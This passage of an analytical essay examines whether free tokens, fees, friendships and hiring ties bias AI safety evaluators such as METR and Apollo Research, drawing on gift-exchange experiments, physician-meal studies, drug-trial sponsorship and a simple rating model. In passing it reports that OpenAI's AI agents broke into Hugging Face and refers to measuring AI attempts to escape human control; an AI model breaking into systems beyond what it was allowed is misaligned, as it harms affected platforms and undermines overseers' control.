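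Bak-Coleman writes that his concern is the structure, not anyone's intentions, and he does not claim to have found a slanted report. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the connections would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine evaluators of oil companies funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would be suspicious. But an evaluator could fail this test and still be fair, so the map is better evidence about whether the public should be expected to trust evaluators than about whether their judgement is biased.

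### Friends and future employers

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR investigated the break-in. Curi (2026) reported in Axios's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, she was not investigating an organisation her husband helped to govern, but his appointment may still affect how people see the findings.

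Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. Someone who makes that move may find it hard to criticise former colleagues or decisions they took part in. An evaluator who hopes to move to a lab has a reason to impress it. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard fails to cover job offers pending during an assessment.

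The rewards can be much larger than a salary. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Few evaluators will ever face an offer like that, and Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

There is little experimental evidence that closeness matters. It made no clear difference to the advisers Moore and colleagues studied, but the closeness in that study came from a short conversation with a stranger, which is a poor substitute for years of friendship. The claim that personal ties matter more than money is therefore plausible but untested.

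### What defenders of close access reply

Evaluators who keep their distance from a lab may have nothing worthwhile to judge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a lab is using a model internally, and many depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Outsiders can't test those procedures by questioning the model.

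Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still convincing. A slightly biased evaluator who can read the training records may be more useful to the public than an impartial one who can't. But the argument shows only that evaluators need access, not that the lab should choose who gets it or decide when it ends.

A second defence is that most people who can do this work come from the same small community. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been close-knit and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a lab would rule out many of the people most likely to notice a subtle problem. This is a good reason to tolerate some ties, but a weaker reason to let an evaluator assess a close friend's work when a colleague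 without that tie could do it.

Evaluators can also point out that they disclose their ties. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports, and Gyges's case against METR begins with METR's own words. Critics can make such specific arguments only about fairly open organisations. Still, a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at a lab can't tell how the report would have read without those friendships.

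### The charge that evaluators lean against the labs

According to Curi, some critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious dangers, and Bak-Coleman notes that the movement's money helped many of the forum's organisations to grow. These critics presumably fear that evaluators from this background expect disaster and interpret ambiguous evidence to match, and so judge labs too harshly rather than too leniently.

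The charges that evaluators exaggerate the dangers of AI and that they are too friendly with labs could both be true. An evaluator might exaggerate the dangers in general while being gentler with Anthropic than with its rivals. Comparing one evaluator's reports on several labs could reveal favouritism, and comparing them with reports by evaluators from other backgrounds could reveal exaggeration.

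The Axios article gives no example of a finding distorted by effective altruism, so the charge rests on association, like much of the case about friendships. Alarming findings also may not always hurt a lab. Curi notes that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models, and customers who read that a model is frighteningly good at hacking also learn that it is very good at programming.

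## Whether gift effects last outside the laboratory and reach organisations

The case against gifts relies mainly on Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, in which students repaid a gift worth a few cents within minutes of receiving it. An AI evaluator may use a lab's free tokens for months before it publishes a report, and the analyst who writes the report may never have asked for them. People who think fees or access matter more can accept the student results and still doubt that gratitude lasts under those conditions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from studies of temporary workers, doctors and drug trials.

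### Workers who got a surprise raise

For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired 19 students to type the details of a university library's books into a database. Posters had promised $12 an hour for a single six-hour job. After explaining the task, the researchers told nine of them they would get $20 an hour instead. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, and they knew the job was a one-off, so working harder could not earn them another raise.

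| Part of the day | Books entered on $12 an hour | Books entered after the raise to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 minutes | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Second 90 minutes | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Third 90 minutes | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Last 90 minutes | 39.6 | 40.3 |

The students who got the raise entered about a quarter more books at first, but after three hours the two groups were working at almost the same rate. Over the whole day, the employer paid 67% more per student, and the students entered 10% more books.

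The effect of a gift also faded when Gneezy and List sent 23 students door to door to raise money for a research centre. Those who learned on the day that they would earn $20 an hour instead of $10 collected $11.00 an hour before lunch, while the others collected $6.40. After lunch the figures were $7.03 and $6.63. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the drop, because 13 of the students worked again the next morning, and those with the raise still did no better than the others.

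Gneezy and List suggest that people get used to what they have. A student who expected $12 and gets $20 compares the two at first, but within a few hours she sees $20 as her normal wage. This fits Malmendier and Schmidt's model, in which people feel little gratitude for a gift they expect.

These samples are tiny, though. In the library, three of the nine students who got the raise account for about two-thirds of their group's decline, while four others slowed by three books or fewer, so a different nine might have produced a different pattern.

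### How easy it is to return the favour

Later experiments with hired workers have produced conflicting results, and Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra describe the evidence as mixed. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List, Malmendier and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest in-person experiment of this kind.

Researchers hired 446 people for a day to fill envelopes for charities in 20-minute batches. For the last two batches, the charity doubled some workers' pay from $7 to $14 a batch, gave others a gift-wrapped thermos worth $14, and cut a third group's pay to $3. None of these changes made a significant difference to output. Workers typically filled about 35 envelopes per batch. Those with doubled pay filled 0.4 more than workers on the usual rate, and those given a thermos filled 1.1 fewer. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than 5.6% from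 the extra money, which is far smaller than the early jump in the library.

This result may be weaker evidence against the theory of gift exchange than it looks, because the workers barely responded to ordinary incentives either. Paying them 20 cents per envelope, instead of a fixed amount, raised output by only 12%. Perhaps most of them were already working about as fast as they comfortably could, so even grateful workers had little room to speed up.

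DellaVigna and colleagues therefore measured something workers could vary more easily, which was how long they stayed after a job. They paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry and then asked them to stay for up to another hour. Workers who had received no gift and were offered no further pay stayed 2.5 minutes on average. A surprise $15 added 5.6 minutes and a thermos added 4.2. A thermos given *before* the two hours added 6.6 minutes, so its effect had not faded by the end of the job. In an online version with about 2,000 workers, a gift of 40 cents raised the number of addresses people checked without pay from about four to six.

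Payment had a much larger effect. Workers offered 25 cents a minute stayed 15.6 minutes on average, and those offered 50 cents stayed about half an hour. This gives some support to people who worry more about fees than gifts, although the workers were choosing how long to work rather than judging anyone.

The researchers calculated that the cash gifts could have improved workers' feelings toward the employer by the same amount in all three experiments. If so, the gift made no visible difference to envelope-filling because filling envelopes faster is hard. An evaluator needs no extra effort to write "isolated failure" instead of "early warning", so goodwill too weak to make someone work faster might still change how she words a finding. But softening a safety finding, unlike staying late to help an employer, could harm the public, so a conscientious evaluator should find it much harder to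 do.

*Addressing the Lab-Field Debate with Laboratory Gift Exchange Experiments* identifies three conditions under which workers are more likely to repay a gift: they are rich relative to the firm, their effort is worth more to the firm than it costs them, and they have few other ways to respond. AI evaluators clearly meet only the second condition, since mild wording takes little effort and could be worth a lot to a lab. They are much poorer than the labs, and they can show gratitude in other, harmless ways, such as reporting bugs promptly.

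Another of DellaVigna and colleagues' results fits poorly with Malmendier and Schmidt's model, in which a grateful person gives more weight to the giver's gains. When a donor had promised to match any money the letters raised, doubling each envelope's value to the charity, workers filled less than 2% more envelopes. Gifts also had no clearly larger effect on workers who knew their extra work was especially valuable. If evaluators are similar, a grateful one might do a lab small favours out of habit, but be no more lenient when the lab has billions of dollars at stake than when it has little to gain.

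### Doctors and free meals

Doctors resemble evaluators more closely than temporary workers do. Doctors have professional training and a duty to someone other than the giver, and they often choose among several drugs they could defend prescribing. Drug companies also give them many small gifts, and US law requires the companies to report them.

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, linked those reports to the prescriptions of 279,669 doctors, looking at four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were for meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely to prescribe the promoted drug than doctors who had accepted none. The odds were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and 118% higher for the antidepressant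 desvenlafaxine.

The 118% higher odds for desvenlafaxine amount to a small absolute difference, because the drug made up only 0.6% of prescriptions for drugs of its type. If a doctor would otherwise have chosen it for 6 in every 1,000 such prescriptions, the higher odds would mean about 13 in 1,000. For rosuvastatin, which had a larger share, the same calculation gives a rise from 88 to about 102 in 1,000.

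The meals may not have caused the difference, and DeJong and colleagues describe their result only as an association. Sales representatives have good reason to visit doctors who already like their product. The study also counted prescriptions from all of 2013 but meals only from August to December, so many of the prescriptions came before the meals. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates, but that too could reflect which doctors the companies chose to target.

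*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) dealt with this problem by comparing each doctor with herself over time. It followed more than 20,000 doctors who treated cancer patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, from 2014 to 2018. After a doctor received a payment connected with a cancer drug, spending on her prescriptions of that drug rose by 4%. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Again, almost all the payments were meals, and 90% were worth less than $35.

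A doctor's long-standing preferences can't explain a jump in her prescriptions for a drug in the month she was taken to lunch. The jump could still reflect her growing interest in the drug if representatives tend to visit just as that interest is rising. A more serious problem is that the meal usually comes with a sales pitch, so she may be responding to the pitch rather than the meal.

Carey and colleagues found no improvement in patients' survival, and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. This suggests that the pitch didn't teach doctors anything useful. But it could still have persuaded them, so the result doesn't show that the meal itself influenced them. Free tokens don't come with a sales pitch, which might make them less influential than a meal. However, lab staff explain their safety work to evaluators, who may find it hard to tell whether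 an explanation is sound or just persuasive.

An effect of 4% is far smaller than the 29 percentage points in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment with students. Suppose an evaluator with no lab support would call 50 out of every 100 borderline failures "isolated", and that each report contains ten such failures. A 4% increase would raise the 50 to 52, changing one judgement in every five reports. An increase of 29 percentage points would raise it to 79, changing about three judgements in every report. The smaller figure is probably the better guide because it comes from professionals at work, but prescribing a drug is a very different decision from interpreting a safety test.

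The effect of one meal fades, but many doctors receive more than one. In Carey and colleagues' data, 29% of the doctor-drug pairs with any payment had six or more over the five years. A lab that supplies tokens continuously is more like a drug representative who keeps coming back. Neither Carey and colleagues' study nor the library experiment settles whether repeated gifts renew the recipient's goodwill or merely become routine.

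Doctors may also misjudge how much gifts affect them. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review, describes doctors who attended a drug company's all-expenses-paid symposium. They later prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often, yet insisted that the trip had made no difference.

The same review found no significant link between free lunches and requests to add the company's drug to a hospital's official list. Such a request is more public than a prescription, and perhaps doctors are more careful when they have to justify themselves to colleagues. An evaluator's published report is more like the request than the prescription. But doctors whom companies had paid to attend symposia or do research made more of these requests, so having to justify themselves to colleagues may not be much protection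 against larger payments. Another possible explanation is that the companies paid doctors who already favoured their drugs.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Doctors receive free meals as individuals, while evaluators usually receive tokens as organisations. Drug trials offer more evidence about organisations, because companies pay for many trials of their own products.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate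 for results and low for conclusions.

Sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, the practice of keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An AI evaluator could likewise run every test correctly and still produce a biased report.

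The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies did. This finding comes closest to an evaluator's discretion, because the researchers had to decide how to interpret results they already had. However, it rests on only six papers, and companies' own staff carried out some sponsored studies. They have much stronger reasons than gratitude to favour the product.

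Comparing all sponsored trials with all others is also crude, since companies might test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials in which different funders had tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

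Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved in the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and it shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide.

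Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Labs could influence AI evaluations in similar ways:

| How a sponsor can get a better result | Possible equivalent in AI evaluation | Does it require a grateful researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing its more effective drugs | A lab invites evaluators to test only its safest model | No |
| Comparing its drug with a weak alternative | A lab suggests comparing its model with a riskier one | No |
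| Leaving poor results unpublished | A lab vetoes a report or removes findings | No |
| Drawing a conclusion more favourable than the results | An evaluator describes a warning sign as a glitch | No, but gratitude could contribute |

The drug trials are therefore strong evidence that funders can bias what organisations publish, but weak evidence about gifts, because most of the sponsorship is a fee or pays for the company's own research. Of the items in the table, gratitude could plausibly affect only the wording of conclusions, where Cochrane's evidence is weakest.

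Results also tend to favour the sponsor when industry shares the cost with other funders. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. The difference could reflect what each kind of trial was designed to test as much as who paid for it.

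### Who inside an evaluator receives the gift

In the experiments with workers, researchers gave the gift to the same person whose behaviour they measured. A doctor who accepts lunch also receives the gift personally. At an AI evaluator, however, a director might ask a lab for free tokens, an engineer might use most of them, and an analyst might write the report.

None of these experiments gave something to an organisation and then measured the judgement of a member who hadn't personally received it. Anyone who believes that free tokens influence evaluators' reports is therefore assuming that an organisation's gratitude reaches its analysts, which these studies didn't test.

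One experiment does suggest that it matters whether a gift feels personal, although it varied who would benefit from the repayment, not who received the gift. In *Managerial Payoff and Gift-Exchange in the Field*, a higher wage led workers to produce more only when their manager would personally gain from the extra output, and the increase came entirely from workers who scored high on agreeableness. This counts against Akerlof's idea that people treat institutions like persons.

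If evaluators behave similarly, an analyst might feel little gratitude for credits that arrive automatically through a company scheme, but more if a friend at the lab had arranged them and would be embarrassed by a harsh report. The personal ties that critics of METR describe could then make a gift more influential than it would be between strangers.

A gift to an organisation could still influence an individual analyst's work in several ways. She might use the free tokens in her own research, which would make her a recipient too. Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, which is more personal than sharing an account with colleagues. A grateful director could soften a report while editing it, even if the analyst felt no gratitude. And an analyst who knows that her employer couldn't afford its research without free tokens might be careful not to annoy the lab, though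 out of fear rather than gratitude.

Researchers could test this by giving computing credits from a lab to a randomly chosen half of a set of evaluation teams, and telling only some of the analysts on those teams. All the analysts would then judge the same records of a model's behaviour. If only those who knew about the credits became more lenient, keeping analysts unaware of a lab's support would remove much of the problem. If their teammates who didn't know became more lenient too, the influence would have to come through their colleagues.

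## Where a gift and a fee bind differently

A lab could give an evaluator $100,000 of free tokens, or pay it $100,000 to test a model and write a report. In either case the evaluator might go easier on the lab, out of gratitude for the gift or in the hope of another fee. Nobody has tested which motive is stronger in AI evaluators, so a comparison has to start from the terms of each arrangement.

### What the evaluator owes, and for how long

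| Question | Gift | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| What does the evaluator owe? | Nothing stated | The work in the contract |
| When has it paid its debt? | No fixed point | When it delivers the work |
| Who sets the amount? | The lab | Both sides |
| What can a court enforce? | Usually nothing | Payment and delivery, but not leniency |
| When can the lab stop? | Usually at any time | Usually when the contract ends |

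A contract might require an evaluator to run 200 tests and deliver a report by March. If someone at the lab later hints that the evaluator owes them more, it can point to the contract. An evaluator given free tokens has no agreement that defines what it owes. It may decide that it owes nothing, since nobody asked for anything, or it may feel indebted without knowing how much would repay the gift. It has few things that a rich company wants, and a reassuring report is one of them.

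Even a detailed contract leaves the important judgements to the evaluator, though. It can fix the number of tests, but it can't settle in advance whether a failure is isolated or an early sign of a wider problem.

Once a fee has been paid and the work delivered, neither side owes the other anything. It is less clear when someone has finished repaying a gift. The students in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment met new partners in every round, so we can't tell whether one favourable choice would have been enough for them. An evaluator that goes easy on a lab once may feel that it has repaid the gift of tokens, or it may feel just as warmly toward the lab when it writes its next report.

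The lab and the evaluator negotiate a fee, and outsiders can compare it with what consultants charge for similar work, so a fee of three times the usual rate looks suspicious. Free credits have no usual rate, and the lab alone decides how many to give. It may give $200,000 of credits to an evaluator that would have been comfortable with $20,000.

A good contract protects the evaluator, because the lab has to pay for a finished report even if it dislikes the findings. A court can enforce only what the contract requires, and no respectable contract requires a lenient report. If the lab gives the evaluator free tokens instead, it can usually cut them off halfway through without breaking any promise if it dislikes how the evaluation is going.

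Neither a gift nor a fee protects the evaluator from losing the lab's support later. The lab can decline to renew a contract or stop supplying tokens, and an evaluator that relied on either when hiring people will worry about this. The worry disappears when the gift or fee is clearly one-off.

### A simple model of the two pressures

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. An evaluator has to rate how reassuring an AI model's safety record is, from 0 to 100. The evidence supports a rating of *s*, and the evaluator reports *r*. Overrating the model has a cost, because colleagues may object and the evaluator may feel uneasy about it. This cost is *(k/2)(r − s)²*, so a departure from the evidence that is twice as large costs four times as much. A low *k* means high discretion, because the evaluator can shift its rating cheaply. (Malmendier and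 Schmidt used the same letter for something else.)

Gratitude, *g*, and expected future income, *f*, pull the rating toward the lab. Both measure what each extra point in the lab's favour is worth to the evaluator, so it chooses the *r* that maximises:

*(g + f)r − (k/2)(r − s)²*

One more point always brings the evaluator *g + f*. The cost of that point is *k(r − s)*, which is zero when the report matches the evidence and grows as the report moves away from it. The evaluator keeps raising its rating until the gain and the cost are equal, at *g + f = k(r − s)*, which gives:

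*r = s + (g + f)/k*

The tilt is therefore *(g + f)/k*. A large fee doesn't necessarily make *f* large. A $500,000 contract that the lab must renew whatever the report concludes adds nothing to *f*, because leniency doesn't make the money more likely to arrive.

Suppose the evidence supports a rating of 40, and money is measured in thousands of dollars. A grateful evaluator acts as if each point in the lab's favour were worth $2,000 to it, so *g* is 2. Another evaluator hopes for future work worth $500,000 and believes each point raises its chance of getting it by one percentage point. Each point is therefore worth $5,000 to that evaluator, so *f* is 5. Overrating the model by ten points costs an evaluator $25,000 when discretion is high (*k* = 0.5) and $250,000 when it is low (*k* = 5).

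| Lab support | *g* | *f* | Rating with high discretion | Rating with low discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| One-off gift | 2 | 0 | 44 | 40.4 |
| One-off flat fee | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Renewable fee | 0 | 5 | 50 | 41 |
| Renewable gift | 2 | 5 | 54 | 41.4 |

If customers worried about any rating below 45, only the renewable arrangements would change their minds, and only when discretion was high.

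The renewable fee is worse than the one-off gift here because the example sets *f* higher than *g*. The two would affect the evaluator equally if each point raised its chance of getting the future work by 0.4 percentage points instead of one. People who worry about gifts and people who worry about fees can both accept this formula, in which case they disagree about the size of *g* and *f*.

The renewable gift is the worst of all, and it probably best describes free tokens that arrive every year. The argument that free tokens are harmless because gratitude fades addresses only *g*.

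In the model, *f* can also be negative. An evaluator's donors might give less for each point of leniency, because they pay for scrutiny or because they expect AI to be dangerous. If each point brought in $5,000 in fees but lost the evaluator $6,000 in donations, *f* would be −1 and the rating with high discretion would be 38, which is too harsh. Removing lab money doesn't guarantee an accurate report if the money that replaces it also depends on the findings.

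The formula leaves out at least one observed pressure. It predicts no bias from a one-off flat fee, but the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues favoured their clients even on a fixed fee, perhaps because their job was to help one side. The formula also assumes that a flat fee creates no gratitude, which needs closer examination.

### Whether a fair price settles the debt

Once people have paid a plumber's bill, most feel no further debt to the plumber, and the plumber feels none to them. Heyman and Ariely (2004), in *Effort for Payment*, offered a theory of why money might have this effect. In their account, people treat a request for help as a favour when nobody mentions money, and they try hard whatever they get in return. Once money comes up, they treat the request as a job and match their effort to the pay.

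In one of their experiments, 159 students spent three minutes dragging circles across a computer screen, a task the researchers chose because it was dull. Students who received 10 cents dragged fewer circles than students who received nothing. Students who received $4 dragged more than the 10-cent group, but no more than the unpaid group. Others received jelly beans, and whether they got five beans or half a pound made no clear difference.

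Heyman and Ariely also asked 614 students how likely other people would be to help load a sofa into a van, and timed how long 90 students persisted with an unsolvable number puzzle. They reported that in both studies, naming the price of a chocolate reward made people respond as if it were cash.

These results are uncertain because *Expression of Concern* (Bauer and Ariely, 2021) lists 13 places where the paper's statistics did not match a recalculation. If the recalculated values are right, six results reported as significant were not. Ariely could not find the original data, so nobody can check which values are correct. The jelly-bean experiment is the least affected, because none of its four mismatches changes a conclusion. The results about priced chocolate are among the worst affected. The psychologist Gregory Francis (2023) reconstructed data from the paper's graphs and concluded that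 the original inferences "might be valid".

A large replication of the sofa study is a better guide. In *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked 2,203 Americans to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely an average person was to help. The average rating was 3.6 for a reward of 50 cents and 7.2 for $5, compared with 5.1 for a candy bar and 6.3 for a box of chocolates. So people cared more about the amount when the reward was cash, but they also cared when it was chocolate.

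Naming the price of the chocolate made almost no difference to the effect of a larger reward, which raised the rating by 1.1 points with a price and 1.2 without one. Americans rated help 2.5 points more likely when nobody mentioned payment than when the reward was 50 cents, but this difference disappeared among 999 British participants who each rated every version of the story.

This evidence gives the plumber theory only modest support. Cash seems to make people ask whether they are getting enough. But the participants in the replication were guessing how strangers would behave, and no one in any of these studies had to judge the person who had paid them. Feeling fairly paid could also create goodwill by itself.

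### A gift on top of a fair wage

If paying people a fair price settles all that they are owed, a small present on top should not affect them much. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011), in *The Currency of Reciprocity*, tested this on workers hired to enter a German university library's books into a database. The job lasted three hours, paid €12 an hour and offered no chance of further work. Before they started, some workers learned that they would also receive a small extra as thanks.

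| Extra on top of €12 an hour | Workers | Output compared with no extra |
|---|---|---|
| €7 in cash | 34 | +5% (could be chance) |
| Thermos flask worth €7 | 15 | +25% |
| The same flask with its price showing | 15 | +21% |
| Choice between the flask and €7 | 22 | +25% |
| €7 folded into an origami shirt | 18 | +29% |

The 35 workers in the comparison group received only their wages. Everyone had agreed to €12 an hour, so the wage already covered the work, yet most of the extras given to other workers still produced a large response. An evaluator that charges a lab the full market price could presumably still respond to a gift.

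Of the 22 workers who could choose between the flask and the money, 18 took the money, yet they still worked as hard as those who were given the flask. A simple preference for the flask therefore doesn't explain the effect. Kube and colleagues suggest that the workers were responding to the time and trouble someone had taken, which would also explain why a folded banknote did so much better than a plain one. They add that the price tag and the folded banknote count against Heyman and Ariely's theory, since both made the money obvious and neither spoiled the effect.

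If this is right, the dollar value of a lab's support is a poor guide to the gratitude it produces. Automatic credits from a company scheme are like the plain €7. If an engineer gives up a weekend to get an evaluator's software working on the lab's systems, that help is closer to the origami, and no accounts would record it.

The groups were small, and the later envelope-filling experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues found no benefit from a thermos, so it would be unwise to rely on the 25%. The workers also repaid the gift by making fewer mistakes as well as working faster, with 91% of books correct in the origami group against 81% in the comparison group. A grateful evaluator might likewise test a model more thoroughly, which would help the public and any lab that wants to know about its own faults. Gratitude becomes a problem when what the giver wants conflicts with the job.

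### Bribes, gifts and the threat of retaliation

In *Bribing versus gift-giving*, Lambsdorff and Frank (2010) studied a case with that conflict. Some students played officials, and others played businesspeople who paid an official in the hope of winning a public contract. Giamattei, who later extended the game, reports in *To Bribe or Not To Bribe* (2010) that each businessperson started with €25, paid the official €20 and chose whether to call the payment a gift or a bribe.

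The official could then report the payment, keep it and award the contract to a better firm, or award the contract to the payer. If the official chose the payer, the businessperson earned €35, the official had to spend half of the €20 to arrange the award, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières lost an €8 donation. Finally, the businessperson could report the official, which left both with nothing.

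Of the 175 officials, 58% kept the money and gave nothing back, 27% reported the payment and only 15% returned the favour. The students in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment favoured the giver far more often, but doing so cost them nothing, whereas an official who returned the favour ended up with €10 instead of €20. An official who cared only about money would return the favour only if the chance of being punished for keeping the €20 was above 50%.

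Lambsdorff and Frank found that the payers who most preferred the word "bribe" were more willing to punish an official who took the money and gave them nothing. They concluded that gifts influence officials less effectively than bribes, because a gift doesn't signal that the giver will retaliate. The label may not have caused the difference, since people who choose the word "bribe" may be more vindictive to begin with.

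This is some of the best experimental support for the view that fear influences behaviour more than gratitude does, at least when returning a favour is expensive. An evaluator with high discretion gives up very little by being lenient, so the officials' low rate of repayment may not carry over to evaluators, but the effect of threatened retaliation probably does. In the game, punishing an official cost the businessperson the last €5. A lab can punish an evaluator simply by hiring a different one next year, and it can say that it wanted a fresh perspective.

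### METR refuses money and Apollo Research refuses gifts

METR and Apollo Research evaluate many of the same labs but have nearly opposite funding policies. METR says it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by "relying on support from a wide range of independent donors". It says this outside money leaves it free to pursue the most promising research and helps make that research as accurate as possible. METR now refuses donations even from individual lab employees, which it used to be open to within limits, but it accepts free tokens from the labs.

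Apollo Research argues that "evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work" and hopes that AI evaluation will come to resemble larger, older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "a fair market value". Apollo refuses any payment that depends on its findings, and it refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It presents fees as the right approach until the field develops better ones.

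Under METR's policy, no lab can threaten its payroll. The labs' renewable gift of tokens still brings some gratitude and some fear of losing them. That fear is limited because METR could buy tokens with donors' money. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. If its tokens would cost $3 million a year at full price, an invented figure, a year's supply would equal about 4% of that sum. METR could presumably afford this, although its donors might not like their money going to the companies under examination. METR also needs access from the labs, which donors' money can't buy, and the policy does little about that pressure.

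Apollo's policy deals better with gratitude. A lab that pays the full price for an evaluation has done Apollo no favour, and the ban on other grants means it can't easily do it one. Kube and colleagues' results suggest that this ban is worth having even for an organisation that is already fairly paid. Apollo does not say in its published norms whether free tokens count as a grant.

The remaining pressure is the hope of the next contract. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so even a fairly priced contract can be very hard to replace. In a market with hundreds of clients, a fair price would remove much of this pressure too. If Apollo could replace any lab with another client at the same rate, it would lose little income when one left, and the lab would have no quasi-rent (income above what Apollo could earn elsewhere) to threaten.

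Apollo's dependence on future business may also be growing. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It has raised money from investors and is setting up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Labs could therefore buy these tools as well as its evaluations.

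None of the investors Apollo named is a lab. Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put its mission first. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote the independent one. Philanthropy will continue to pay for some of Apollo's research.

METR's policy probably removes the larger pressure. Rating agencies became more generous when they depended on issuers' fees, while the drug companies' meals changed doctors' prescriptions only slightly. None of this evidence comes from AI evaluation, so the advantage is uncertain, and the policy depends on METR's unusual success with donors. An evaluator that can't raise tens of millions of dollars may have to choose between charging labs and closing. Apollo's rules are a sensible way for such an organisation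 to take lab money, and they would be safer if it also had plenty of other income.

### Arrangements that are partly gift and partly fee

Some contracts are part gift and part fee. Suppose consultants would charge $200,000 for an evaluation, and a lab pays $260,000. The extra $60,000 is a gift, like the generous wages in Akerlof's account of the ledger clerks. If the lab is likely to hire the evaluator again, the $60,000 is also a quasi-rent, because the evaluator could earn only $200,000 elsewhere. Overpayment therefore increases both *g* and *f*. It can also be hard to detect, since few evaluators publish their contracts and embedded evaluation is too new to have a going rate.

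Either a lab or an evaluator can give the other a gift in the form of a discount. If a lab offers evaluators a special price on tokens, such as half price, the gift is the difference between that price and what another customer of the same size would pay. A bulk discount that anyone could get is ordinary business.

Sometimes the evaluator gives the discount. METR gave Anthropic its staff's time when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment. Its staff may therefore see some of the free tokens METR receives as a return for their work, and may be less grateful than the value of the tokens would suggest. An evaluator that worked cheaply because it intended to charge later would be low-balling, and would have a strong reason to keep the lab happy until the better-paid contracts arrived.

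Free credits for testing the lab's model can become a gift once the test is over. Suppose a lab provides $100,000 of credits and the evaluation uses $70,000. The remaining $30,000 is a gift if the evaluator can spend it on its own research, but not if the lab closes the account when the report is finished. The evaluator may not know in advance which will happen. If the lab leaves the account open after a favorable report but closes it after a critical one, it has in effect made a payment that depends on the findings.

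An evaluator could suspect such a condition even if no one stated it. Bahník points out in *Factors influencing the perception of transactions as gifts or bribes* that a bribe may come without any explicit agreement to return the favour, so observers have to guess from the context whether it is one. A lab could reduce the guesswork by fixing the amount and the closing date before testing begins.

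Those terms would not cover tokens that an evaluator uses to study another company's model. For example, an evaluator might use free Claude tokens to write software for testing OpenAI's models. Anthropic's gift would then make a report on its competitor cheaper to produce, while OpenAI would have given nothing. Any gratitude to Anthropic would matter most when the evaluator next compares the two labs.

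## Where evaluators have room to judge, and whether their reports show a tilt

A lab's support, whether gift or fee, can bias an evaluator only where the evaluator has a choice to make. Evaluators of AI models make many choices, partly because their science is young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that labs don't make the kind of standardised claims an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

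### One evaluation from start to finish

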